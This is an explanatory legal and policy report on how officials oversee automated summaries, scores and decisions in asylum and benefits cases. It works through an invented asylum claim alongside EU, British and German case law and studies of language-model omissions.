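# Human Oversight of Automated Outputs in Administrative Decisions: Accuracy and Thoroughness

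## How automated tools enter administrative decisions

An administrative decision is a public authority's ruling on one person's rights or duties, such as a grant of asylum, a refusal of benefits or a tax bill. Authorities in many countries now use software for part of this work. Some programs calculate entitlements, others score applicants for risk or summarise their files, and a few issue the decision themselves. Human oversight is any arrangement for people to check, correct or stop such a tool, in single cases or across the whole system. Usually the authority keeps an official responsible for the result and expects her to notice when the software has gone wrong. How likely she is to notice depends a good deal on the stage of the decision at which the software is used.

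### The stages of a decision

Before an official looks at any evidence, she has to know that the decision is hers to make. The Queensland Ombudsman's *Decision-making checklist* (2025), a guide for agencies in that Australian state, starts with the legal power, the official's authority to use it and the time limit. She then gathers evidence, such as forms, interviews, medical letters and records from other agencies. Making findings of fact from that evidence is a separate step, because a claimant's statement that something happened is only evidence, and the official still has to decide whether it did. Ombudsman Tasmania advises officials to record each finding, the information they considered and the reason for the finding.

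Next she applies the rule to the facts. Some rules leave her no choice once the facts are clear, while others give her discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, gives some typical signs of discretion, such as the word "may" in the statute or a broad standard like "fit and proper person". Last, she writes down her reasons so that the person affected can understand the result and a tribunal or court can review it.

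In an invented case, Mrs K. asks for asylum. Her file holds a form, a medical letter, some reports on her country and a 50-page interview transcript. For forty pages she talks mostly about her husband, whom the police arrested after a demonstration. She says she never joined a political party herself and left the country four months after his arrest on her own passport. On page 41, in an answer about her mother's health, she mentions that policemen came to her mother's flat in March and asked for Mrs K. by name. The official must decide whether she has good reason to fear persecution, and only the answer on page 41 suggests that the police may be looking for her.

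### Accuracy, omission and thoroughness

Suppose a tool condenses the interview to three sentences: "Police arrested the claimant's husband after a demonstration. The claimant belonged to no party. She left the country four months later on her own passport."

Every sentence in the summary is true to the transcript, so the summary is fully accurate. An output is accurate when what it says is true to the evidence or the facts it reports. (An output is whatever the tool gives the official: a summary, a search answer, a score, a flag, a recommendation or a draft decision.) The summary still misleads because it leaves out a relevant fact, the visit to the mother's flat. A relevant fact missing from an output is called an omission.

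Thoroughness is wider than either and applies to the whole examination of the case. It requires someone to gather, read and weigh all the relevant evidence before the decision. In Mrs K.'s interview, nobody asked which police unit came, what they wanted, or whether her mother could write a statement. The examination would therefore not be thorough even if the summary included page 41 and omitted nothing from the transcript.

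Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, put this idea into a form that a program can use. Let R be the requirements in the law and the agency's guidance, and F the facts in the file. The information gap is then

G = {r ∈ R : the facts F do not adequately support r}.

A system should decide a case only if no decisive fact is missing, and otherwise name what is missing. Researchers working with Colorado's labour department wrote 250 questions on unemployment insurance and withheld a decisive fact in 56 per cent of them. They tested four systems from late 2025, which had access to the statute and the state's guidance. The systems answered 84 to 90 per cent of the complete cases correctly. On the incomplete cases, where the right answer was "inconclusive", they averaged 15 per cent, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused the benefit in 68 per cent of those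 cases.

Telling the systems to hold back helped on incomplete cases but hurt performance on complete ones. GPT 5.2 rose from 30 to 90 per cent on the incomplete cases and fell from 85 to 68 per cent on the complete ones. A staged procedure that listed the requirements first, then matched each to the facts, reached 89 per cent on both, so the failure is not a fixed property of language models. However, Afane and colleagues created the gaps by deleting facts from tidy scenarios, and they acknowledge that real files are messier. Page 41, for example, includes the relevant fact but states only part of it.

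### Four kinds of tool

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by what they let officials, auditors and citizens do, including whether anyone can inspect the logic. Its categories range from hand-coded rules, through statistical models that experts can or cannot read, to general-purpose and "agentic" systems. A simpler division is enough for an official deciding a case: programs that apply fixed rules, statistical scores, language models, and decisions made without an official. The fourth category describes how a technology is used more than the technology itself, because any of the first three can be used this way.

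Some tools apply fixed rules exactly as programmers coded them. If the law counts a deadline in working days and the code counts calendar days, the program will mark Mrs K.'s claim as late, along with every similar claim. The official sees the word "late" and a date. She can catch the mistake if she knows the rule and has a reason to count the days herself. Rystrøm and colleagues cite the benefit eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California as real cases, where failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from software that distorted policy. People can read the code in principle, but thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for anyone to follow. A correctly coded rule can also do harm when applied to real data. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment may exclude women on maternity leave.

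**Scores and flags.** A statistical model learns from past cases which features went with which results, then assigns a new case a number or a colour. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. A score can be right about families of a certain type as a group but wrong about the family in question, and the file contains no sentence to check it against. Auditors can read the Allegheny model's coefficients because it is a logistic regression, a comparatively simple formula. With random forests or neural networks, they can only test how the system behaves. The caseworker mostly sees the number, but she knows things that the model does not include. For example, a model that scored Mrs K. on her passport, her route and her party membership would have no field for a visit to her mother's flat.

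Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, search policy documents, answer questions and summarise files. The UK Home Office has tested them on asylum interviews. Their output can be false. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. An official can check such a claim against the source if she has access to the source and enough time.

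Omissions seem to be more common than additions in AI-written summaries. *Gavel* (2026), a test of summaries of long legal cases, found that models left details out of an item at a median rate of 76.5 per cent and added them at a median rate of 26.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the filing date almost always right but scored close to zero on the terms of settlements, which is unsurprising because a date appears in one place and settlement terms have several parts. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), on a Canadian child welfare agency, found that models could trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which notes held information on the family's goals, and that they did worse as cases grew more complex. In medicine, *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) ran a detector over AI-written summaries of 25 hospital admissions, and clinicians confirmed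 an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions in each. Some of this evidence comes from models that newer ones have surpassed, and hospital notes differ from asylum files, but the findings point in the same direction in all three fields.

A summary can also seem good despite omitting essential material. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test built on Korean court work, includes a summary that correctly states that a contract was void because the plaintiff lacked decision-making capacity. The summary leaves out the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's rebuttal. The model being tested accepted it, but the expert rejected it as "directionally correct" but missing legally essential material.

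A second model may not catch what the first one left out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of medical notes, with a single known error in one note of each pair, to measure how reliably language models scored the flawed note lower. The models reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered statements but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's explanation is that an omission leaves no text to point at. It also cites an earlier study in which reviewing physicians caught planted omissions about as often as plain errors, so people may not share this weakness. That is encouraging for human checks, but only where the reviewer has something to compare the summary with, because even a careful official who reads only the summary cannot find what it leaves out of the case file.

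Agentic versions of these models retrieve information themselves. Estonia is upgrading Bürokratt, a government chatbot, so that it can query state databases to answer complicated requests. With such a tool, the omission may occur earlier, when the tool fails to look up a record.

In a **fully automated decision**, no official looks at the case before the decision goes out. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) gives two examples from migration. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa, the system grants the authorisation if its checks find nothing; otherwise, a national unit examines the application. Norway's immigration directorate uses a similar process for some family immigration and citizenship applications. Both programs can approve applications but not refuse them. A wrong approval will probably stay hidden, since the person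 who receives it has no reason to complain. If a program can also refuse applications, the applicant may be the first person to see a wrong refusal.

The law may still name a person as the decision-maker when a decision is automated. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), which guides the drafting of Australian federal statutes, requires a law that authorises automated decisions to nominate a natural person for administrative-law purposes. This gives a court someone to hold answerable, although that person may not have read the file.

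### Why a tool that only assists can shape the result

The UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. When two campaign groups challenged the tool, the department replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". Palmiotto opens with this dispute because the reply was formally correct but did not address the groups' complaint that a high-risk rating brought closer scrutiny. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

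EU data protection law reserves its special safeguards for decisions "based solely" on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice has read this phrase fairly broadly. In the SCHUFA case, it treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself because the bank drew strongly on it. Palmiotto doubts that this test will be as easy to apply where officials visibly keep some discretion, and proposes looking at the output's role in the procedure. Her categories are solely automated decisions, triage, suspicion and evidence.

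In automated triage, a tool sorts cases and sends them to different officials or along different routes. The UK used it for the EU Settlement Scheme, which had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023, and gave the more complex ones to more senior staff. The European Commission considers such sorting low-risk because an official who receives an unsuitable case can pass it on. Palmiotto counters with the example of a hospital emergency room, where a patient wrongly given a green code instead of a red one may come to serious harm. The Commission's argument holds only if the receiving official can tell that the case was misrouted. If the tool files Mrs K.'s case under simple claims, her official may have less time and less experience, and so be less likely to reach page 41.

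An automated tool can enter an administrative decision by flagging people for investigation. Since 2019, a Home Office tool has sorted couples who register to marry into green and red, and a red, or high-risk, rating could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to seventy days. Officials took each of these steps because of the rating. The steps harmed couples well before any final decision, and would have done so even if that decision was right.

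Automated evidence is output that goes into the file as proof of a fact. Germany's asylum authority uses a program that analyses a recording and estimates the speaker's dialect, for instance 60 per cent Levantine Arabic and 20 per cent Gulf. In Canada, a refugee tribunal took away two sisters' status largely because of a facial recognition match. The official weighs such a result with the other evidence, but she cannot question the program as she could a witness, and a doubtful match can damage the claimant's credibility on every other point. Palmiotto concludes that the existing rules should apply according to the function the output serves, so suspicion must still be reasonable and the person must still be able to see the evidence and answer it.

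A summary does not fit neatly into any of these classes. It affects which evidence the official reads closely, even though nobody offers it as proof. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, describes a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to employ temporary foreign workers. Details the tool does not highlight remain in the file, but an officer in a hurry may well treat them as inessential.

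Workplace rules can also encourage caseworkers to follow a tool's output. According to a public register, Avola, a tool for benefits cases, makes no decisions and leaves the final say to the caseworker. The register could not show that, as a civil-society participant in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) pointed out, a caseworker who disagrees with Avola, perhaps when short of time, may have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to inspect. This is one person's account of possible pressure, not a measurement of it. But if only disagreement requires a written justification, a caseworker could go along with the tool even without automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking).

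### The tool's assessment and the official's check

Most disagreement about these tools concerns how accurate and complete their assessments are, and how well officials check them with the files, time and authority they actually have.

People often assess either a tool's accuracy or how thoroughly officials check its output, and take the other as settled. Suppose a tool omits a decisive fact from ten in every hundred transcript summaries. An official who reads every transcript might correct all ten, while an official who reads only the summaries will correct none. Now suppose a better tool omits such a fact from four in a hundred, and the official has stopped checking because it is so seldom wrong. Four people in every hundred will get a decision based on a summary that lacks a decisive fact. That is worse than the poorer tool with an official who reads every transcript and corrects all ten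 errors, but better than the poorer tool with an official who catches half.

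## The duty to establish the facts carefully

Courts usually review whether an authority examined a particular case properly, and rarely review its overall error rate. In EU law, the duty of careful examination, which EU courts usually call the duty of care or of diligence, requires an authority to establish the relevant facts completely and impartially before it decides. German law imposes a duty to investigate by statute, while British judges have developed several separate doctrines that cover many of the same obligations.

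The leading cases that shaped these rules involved ministers, committees and customs officers, not software, so anyone who applies the rules to a language model has to argue by analogy.

### Three EU cases

The most cited case, *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), concerns a scanning electron microscope that the Technical University of Munich imported from Japan between 1979 and 1981. German customs initially let it in free of duty but later demanded DM 31,110 in duty and DM 3,746 in tax. Scientific instruments were exempt only if no European maker produced an equivalent, and the European Commission had decided that a Philips model was equivalent. The Court of Justice declared the Commission's decision invalid.

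The Commission admitted that it always followed a group of experts on such questions, because it had no other information about the instruments. The Court did not object to the use of experts, but it found nothing to show that these experts knew the relevant sciences or had asked anyone who did. The Commission had therefore breached its duty "to examine carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects" of the case. It had also given the university, which knew best what the microscope was for, no chance to explain this to the experts. Finally, it had copied its reasons from an earlier decision.

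The Court said that the authorities could refuse the exemption only if their investigation had established "for certain" that an equivalent existed. This requirement came from the customs rules on scientific instruments and is not a general standard of proof.

Because the Court accepted that the Commission needs some freedom to judge technical matters, it insisted all the more on a proper procedure. Hofmann (2020), in *Between Discretion and Proportionality*, traces this approach to a 1955 case on steel prices. In that case, the Court checked whether the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had carried out the studies and consultations the treaty required, and whether the findings supported its decision.

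In *Oliveira* (1997), a dispute over money from the European Social Fund, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) described the duty more broadly. An authority must decide "on the basis of all information which might have a bearing on the result", according to the passage quoted in Galetta and Hofmann's *Evolving AI-based Automation*. The word "might" is important because an official often cannot tell whether a page matters until somebody has read it. For example, Mrs K.'s answer about her mother's health would have looked safe to skip.

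The Court of Justice set out the fullest test in *Kingdom of Spain v Commission of the European Communities* (2007). Lenzing, an Austrian fibre maker, had complained that Spanish public bodies were keeping a competitor in business by rescheduling its debts and failing to collect them. The Commission eventually found no state aid, reasoning that a private creditor might have acted the same way. A lower court annulled that finding in part, and Spain appealed.

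The Court of Justice ruled against Spain. It held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it contains all the information needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it can support the authority's conclusions, but that they may not replace the authority's economic assessment with their own. The lower court had respected that limit because it had only pointed to contradictions in the Commission's comparison of creditors and to missing evidence on one private creditor and on the debtor's prospects.

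The three-sentence summary of Mrs K.'s interview would meet only the first part of this test, because it cannot support a finding that the police had no interest in her.

Hofmann divides the duty into the amount of information an authority must collect, the quality of that information, and the link between the information and the decision. To collect enough information, the authority may have to look into matters that the parties have not expressly raised. To ensure its quality, the authority must consult outside experts if it lacks the necessary knowledge. The duty therefore covers thoroughness, including the follow-up questions that nobody asked Mrs K. It is limited to facts that are relevant under the rule the official is applying, and no EU court has said that she must read every page regardless of relevance.

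### Who owes the EU duty

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to good administration, and the courts treat careful examination as part of that right. The article applies only to the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, so a national asylum office or a city benefits department cannot breach it.

The duty extends beyond the article because the courts also recognise it as a general principle of EU law, which binds the Member States whenever they act within the scope of that law. Hofmann cites *Mukarubega* (2014), a French case about an order to leave the country, in which the Court of Justice said that national authorities too must examine all relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially. In the same year, in *H.N.*, the Court applied the requirements of good administration to an Irish procedure for people who need protection but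 do not qualify as refugees.

If Mrs K. applies in an EU country that decides asylum claims under EU rules, the general principle requires the official to establish the facts of her case carefully. A dispute over a purely national benefit may fall outside EU law, and then only national law helps the claimant. The same is true of a claim in the United Kingdom, which has left the EU.

The duty protects individuals as well as guiding the administration. Hofmann notes that if the administration breaches it, a court can annul the decision and, in principle, award damages.

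### British doctrines on facts

British courts begin with a less demanding standard. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to end academic selection in local schools. The Education Secretary ordered it to carry out the plan, saying the council was behaving unreasonably. The House of Lords held that the order was unlawful because he had no adequate basis for that view. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". Lawyers call the duty to take such steps the *Tameside* duty of inquiry.

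The word "reasonable" gives the authority considerable latitude. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court summarised the later rulings. The authority itself decides how far to inquire. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because another inquiry would have been sensible. The High Court added that the wider the discretion, the more important it is for the decision-maker to have all the relevant material.

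On this test, an official who relied on the summary of Mrs K.'s interview might be safe if the authority had good grounds to trust its summaries. Her position would be weaker if the authority's own trials had shown that the tool often omitted decisive facts. Compliance with *Tameside* would then depend partly on what the authority knew about the tool, and an authority that had never tested it could hardly claim to have taken reasonable steps to inform itself.

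Under the separate doctrine of **relevant considerations**, an official must take into account whatever the statute expressly or by implication requires, and anything so obviously material that no reasonable official would ignore it. The Supreme Court restated this in 2020 in a case about a third runway at Heathrow. The official normally decides how much weight each consideration deserves. In asylum cases the courts apply "anxious scrutiny", and the Court of Appeal explained in *YH* (2010) that the reasons must show that the official properly considered every factor that might help the applicant.

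Having taken reasonable steps is not obviously a defence here. When the official made the decision, the transcript recorded that policemen had visited and asked for the claimant by name, which might help the claimant's case. If the official did not consider the visit, it should not matter that she had a respectable reason for trusting the summary.

British courts can also correct a **material error of fact**. The leading case is *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), in which two asylum seekers, from Egypt and Afghanistan, relied on reports about their countries that came out after their hearings. The Court of Appeal set four conditions:

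- The tribunal made a mistake about an existing fact, or about whether evidence on some point was available.
- The fact or evidence is uncontentious and open to objective checking.
- The claimant and her advisers were not responsible for the mistake.
- The mistake played a material part in the reasoning, though not necessarily a decisive one.

Suppose the official writes that nothing in the interview suggests any police interest in Mrs K. Someone could dispute whether police came to the flat in March, so the visit itself might not meet the second condition. But anyone can confirm from the transcript that Mrs K. described a visit. The doctrine covers the official's mistake because it was about the existence of evidence.

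The three doctrines, which a 2026 legal opinion applies to the Home Office's asylum tools, therefore address different failures. *Tameside* suits cases where nobody asked the follow-up questions. The doctrine of relevant considerations suits cases where the official did not consider a fact in the file, and error of fact suits cases where the decision states something the file contradicts.

### The German duty to investigate

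Under section 24(1) of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, the authority investigates the facts on its own initiative. It decides how and how far to investigate, and it is not bound by what the parties say or the evidence they offer. Section 24(2) requires it to consider all circumstances that matter in the individual case, including those that favour the person concerned.

Since 2017, section 24(1) has had a third sentence, which applies when an authority uses automatic equipment to issue administrative acts, the German term for binding decisions in individual cases. The authority must then take account of factual statements by the person concerned that matter to the case and that the automated procedure would not pick up.

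Under German tax law, a taxpayer can use a special field in the return to enter information that she thinks the authority should consider. An entry there is a reason to take the return out of the automated process and give it to an official. The program only has to detect that the field has been filled in, without interpreting the entry.

The sentence on automation covers only facts that the person states, so somebody who does not realise that a fact matters may never trigger it, although the general duty to investigate still applies. It also covers only equipment for issuing decisions. A program that summarises a file for an official who then decides probably falls outside the sentence, and the authority would answer for the summary under the ordinary rules of section 24. Those rules are more demanding because they cover every significant circumstance, not just those the person mentions.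 Section 35a permits full automation only where a legal rule allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

A breach of procedure does not always undo the decision. Hofmann notes that section 46 of the German act prevents courts from annulling a decision for a procedural fault that had no effect on its substance, and he considers EU law significantly more protective of procedure. The difference may be smaller than he suggests. In *Kamino* (2014), a customs case that Galetta and Hofmann themselves cite, the Court of Justice held that a failure to hear the person leads to annulment only if the outcome could otherwise have been different. English courts must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different. Page 41 would probably matter enough to the outcome to meet any of these tests, but a missing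 detail about Mrs K.'s schooling probably would not.

### Whether a tool changes the standard

Galetta and Hofmann argue that the duty of care applies to automated procedures as it does to decisions that people make alone. An authority must base its decision on the most complete, accurate, reliable and consistent information possible, and its reasons must show that it did so. If the authority leaves out that a program searched the databases or selected the documents, its reasons cannot show what information the decision rests on.

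Galetta and Hofmann conclude that the authority must keep a record for each individual case. The record should identify the sources of the information, how the system processed it and how the output influenced the result. A general description of the software is not enough. In 2016, France introduced a right to information about the criteria and weights in administrative algorithms. Galetta and Hofmann find the early experience disappointing, because the details of a system may do little to help a person understand the decision in her own case. They are also wary of software that reconstructs a reason for an output afterwards, since that reason may differ from the considerations that produced the result.

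They also say that the reasons for a decision made with an automated tool should be more complete than those for an ordinary one. AI systems rely on statistical probabilities rather than the causal reasoning that a reader expects from an official, so the reader needs more explanation to follow and challenge the result.

This is Galetta and Hofmann's own legal argument, not yet a ruling. None of the three EU cases required an authority to log which documents it consulted. The argument does have support in the microscope case, where the Court of Justice said that it can verify the facts behind a decision only through procedural guarantees, including adequate reasons. A court cannot verify those facts if nobody knows what the tool retrieved.

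A record of sources is less useful when the problem is an omission. Suppose the log correctly shows that the tool processed all 50 pages of Mrs K.'s interview. It would look like good evidence of a complete examination, even though the official never saw the passage about the police. To be useful here, the record would have to include the summary the official received and show whether she opened the transcript. Galetta and Hofmann would like to require generative systems to point to their sources, as some have begun to do. That makes false statements easier to catch but helps less with omissions, which leave no sentence to attach a source to.

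In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales extended a duty of inquiry to the tool itself. It held that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept the details of its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. The court based its ruling on the statutory equality duty and not on *Tameside*, so the ruling does not establish that every authority must test every tool for omissions, although it makes it harder for an authority to rely on a supplier's assurances.

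The duty of care can also count in favour of automation. The opening chapter of Hofmann and Pflücke (2024), *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law*, argues that an authority must use data that are necessary and of sufficient quality, and "arguably" must also use the available technology to analyse them. If a program can search thousands of reports on Mrs K.'s country and an official has time to read five, an authority that refuses to use the program may be less thorough than one that uses it. However, the chapter cites no judgment that found an authority in breach for not using such a program.

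### The objection that no official reads everything

On one view, a lawyer who insists that an official must read the whole transcript whenever a tool has summarised it is demanding something the law never required of people. Officials with heavy caseloads skim files, and ministers read short briefings rather than the underlying evidence. Authorities worked this way long before they had language models, and courts did not strike down every decision because an official had not read all the material.

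An official who relies on an automated output is in a very similar position to the minister in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), a High Court of Australia decision that British courts have followed. The minister had to decide on a grant of land to Aboriginal owners. His department's brief did not mention letters in which a mining company had corrected the record about the location of a uranium deposit. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister cannot read all the papers, may rely on a summary, and may safely miss an insignificant fact. But if the summary leaves out a material fact that he is bound to consider, he has failed to consider it, and his decision is unlawful.

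The English Court of Appeal took up this reasoning in *National Association of Health Stores* (2005), a case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava. The government argued that the law should treat a minister as knowing whatever his civil servants knew. The court rejected this argument, but the challenge to the ban failed because the minister did not have to know the fact missing from his briefing. If a civil servant's knowledge does not automatically count as the minister's, it is hard to see why an official should be treated as having considered text because a program has processed it.

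So the law does not require an official to read everything, but the authority bears the risk of a material omission. That answers the objection in Mrs K.'s case, where the missing fact was plainly material, but it does not settle whether officials may routinely rely on such summaries. The ministers in both cases had departments to support them, and at least one civil servant had presumably read the papers and could explain why the brief left something out. When a program summarises an interview, it is possible that nobody involved in the decision has read page 41 since the interviewer typed it. Reading the file is also a large part of an asylum caseworker's job, unlike a minister's.

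In the microscope case, the Commission could follow its experts only if they had the knowledge that the task required. By analogy, a court might require an authority that routinely relies on a tool to show that the tool can find the relevant facts in interviews like Mrs K.'s. A good record on short, simple files would not prove that. The analogy is imperfect because an expert, unlike a summary, can be questioned at a hearing.

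It is also unclear how much the official must do herself. Galetta and Hofmann doubt that she can usually repeat the investigation by hand, because she would need access to all the databases and time to search them, and she might have to justify the extra effort. European data protection authorities nevertheless expect a human reviewer to consider all the relevant data. Hofmann and Pflücke leave open whether the courts will require a person to redo the whole investigation or accept a more summary review. In Mrs K.'s case, a complete investigation would include reading the 50 pages and probably holding a second interview, while a summary review might involve only a few minutes spent on the three accurate sentences.

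## The case for requiring an official to check each output

In principle, an authority could meet its duty to establish the facts with software alone, if the software were good enough. Many legislators and judges have nevertheless insisted on involving a person, and some of their reasons would apply even to very good software.

### Reasons for a human check

Officials know things that the designers of a tool did not think to include. An official who has interviewed many people from Mrs K.'s country may know that the police there often visit relatives before they arrest anyone, and so would notice the answer about the mother's flat.

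Officials can catch a tool's mistakes even if they are no more accurate than the tool, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose the tool misses a decisive fact in ten files out of a hundred, and an official working alone also misses it in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it in one file (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). In practice, some facts are hard for anyone to spot, so the figure will be higher. The gain disappears if the official reads only the tool's summary.

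An official can also ask for missing information. When Afane and colleagues withheld a decisive fact from unemployment claims, the language models they tested often decided the claims anyway. An official who notices such a gap can telephone the claimant or arrange a second interview. In Mrs K.'s case, the official could ask her what the policemen said to her mother, which analysing the transcript again would not reveal.

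The applicant may also want to answer the case against her. Mrs K. left on her own passport, which suggests that the police were not looking for her. If asked about this, she might explain that a cousin at the border let her through. An official who believed her could then reconsider the rest of the file.

Some lawyers value human involvement as a form of respect, whether or not it improves accuracy. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, a 2024 speech by a judge of the EU's Court of Justice, cites Advocate General Pikamäe, an independent legal adviser to the Court, who believes the EU's limits on automated decisions ultimately protect human dignity. On this argument, the state should not refuse someone protection unless a person has considered her case, even if a program would make fewer mistakes. The argument is much weaker for approvals, since an applicant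 who could get citizenship from a program today would gain little by waiting months for an official to agree.

Finally, an official can answer for the result. Her supervisor can ask why she disbelieved Mrs K., and a tribunal can test her reasons. However, an authority can make her responsible without giving her the time or information to do the job. If she had only ten minutes and a three-sentence summary, blaming her for missing page 41 would be unfair and would do little to prevent the next mistake.

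These reasons call for different kinds of involvement. An official may hear Mrs K. and answer for the decision without reading every page, but the official cannot notice the visit to the flat without reading about it. Legal rules also differ in the involvement they require. Some require only that an official take part in the decision, others that the official be able to change or stop the output, and a few that the official verify the facts behind it.

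### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. It does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision.

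Public authorities will usually rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. That law must contain safeguards, including at least the person's right to obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. Article 22 therefore does not require an official to check every output, and under a suitable statute an official might see a case only if the person asks. The article does not normally apply if an official already takes a real part in the decision.

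This makes it important to know when an official's part in a decision is real. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

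The Court held that Article 22 applies if three conditions are met:

- There is a decision.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing.
- It has legal or similarly significant effects.

The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, which was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score itself was therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

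The Court examined the score that preceded the lender's refusal, and did not ask how carefully anyone at the lender had considered the application. It took this approach because it saw a gap in the law. If only the refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not because it generally lacked the information.

The same reasoning would apply most easily to an authority that buys risk scores from an outside supplier. An authority that runs its own tool holds both the output and the file, so that gap is smaller, but the Court's broad reading of "decision" could still cover the score. The summary of Mrs K.'s interview probably falls outside the judgment, because it contains no score or recommendation and an official who reads it could still decide either way.

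The test also depends on what officials do with a score across many cases. If they refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the score may still count as the decision despite their involvement. But a high rate of agreement does not prove that officials failed to check, because careful officials would also agree with an accurate score most of the time. To find out whether they checked, someone would have to examine the cases in which the score was wrong.

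Article 22 of the GDPR may change. Proposed amendments to the regulation were still under negotiation in mid-2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that an agreement on that package is expected in the first half of 2027.

### Verifying alerts and matches

The Court of Justice required more of officials in an earlier case, *Commission v Spain*, which the civil liberties group Statewatch reprints in *European Court of Justice rule against Spain on refusal of entry* (2006). Mr Farid, an Algerian married to a Spanish citizen, lived with his family in Dublin. When he landed at Barcelona Airport in February 1999, border officials refused him entry because Germany had put an alert about him, without giving a reason, in the Schengen Information System, a database shared by countries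 in Europe's border-free area. Spain also denied a visa to Mr Bouchair, an Algerian who lived in London with his Spanish wife, because of another German alert that gave no reason.

Spain argued that it had only followed the database's rules, which required member countries to refuse people with such alerts. The Court accepted that automatic refusal was part of the system. But EU law allowed Spain to exclude the husband of an EU citizen only if he posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. Germany could enter an alert because of a past sentence or a breach of immigration rules, without assessing whether the man was currently dangerous. Spain could therefore treat the alert as evidence, but needed other information to corroborate it.

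An official can ask further questions when a record is incomplete. In this case, the officials should have asked Germany for its reasons before refusing the two men. A network of national offices existed for this purpose, and its manual required a reply within 12 hours.

The database may have been accurate. Germany had issued the alerts and the Spanish officials had read them correctly, but the officials had not established whether either man was a threat. Advocate General Kokott, whose advice the 2024 speech summarises, added that if Germany had issued an alert unlawfully, a country that followed it automatically would repeat the violation.

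The ruling rests on the rights of EU citizens' families. The Court did not extend the same protection to other travellers, so the ruling does not create a general duty to verify every alert.

The Court applied a duty to verify to a much larger automated system in *Ligue des droits humains*, a Belgian case about passenger name records (the booking data that airlines collect). Under an EU directive, national units check these records against police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) reports that the Court limited the directive's powers to what is strictly necessary.

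The need for a check was unusually clear because, in 2018 and 2019, five out of six people whom the automated processing identified were wrong matches. If a program produces 600 matches at that rate, an official who forwards them all will send the police 500 wrong ones. The Court said that the suitability of the system essentially depended on the check that followed.

A national unit must therefore have a person review each match individually before it passes the data to law enforcement. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that Member States must also give their staff clear, objective criteria for verifying a match. If the reviewer's result differs from the program's, the reviewer's takes precedence. The unit must keep records of the review so that others can check whether it was lawful. The Court had already required individual re-examination of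 positive results in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about automated analysis of phone and internet data.

The passenger figures are good evidence that reviewers can catch errors, since human review exposed the wrong matches. They do not show how many of the remaining matches reviewers wrongly confirmed. They also leave out people whom the program should have identified but did not, because the review begins only when there is a match. A traveller whom the program misses usually benefits from the mistake, but the omission from Mrs K.'s summary hurts her because the missing fact supports her claim.

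### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes tools that help authorities examine asylum applications or assess eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to:

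- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

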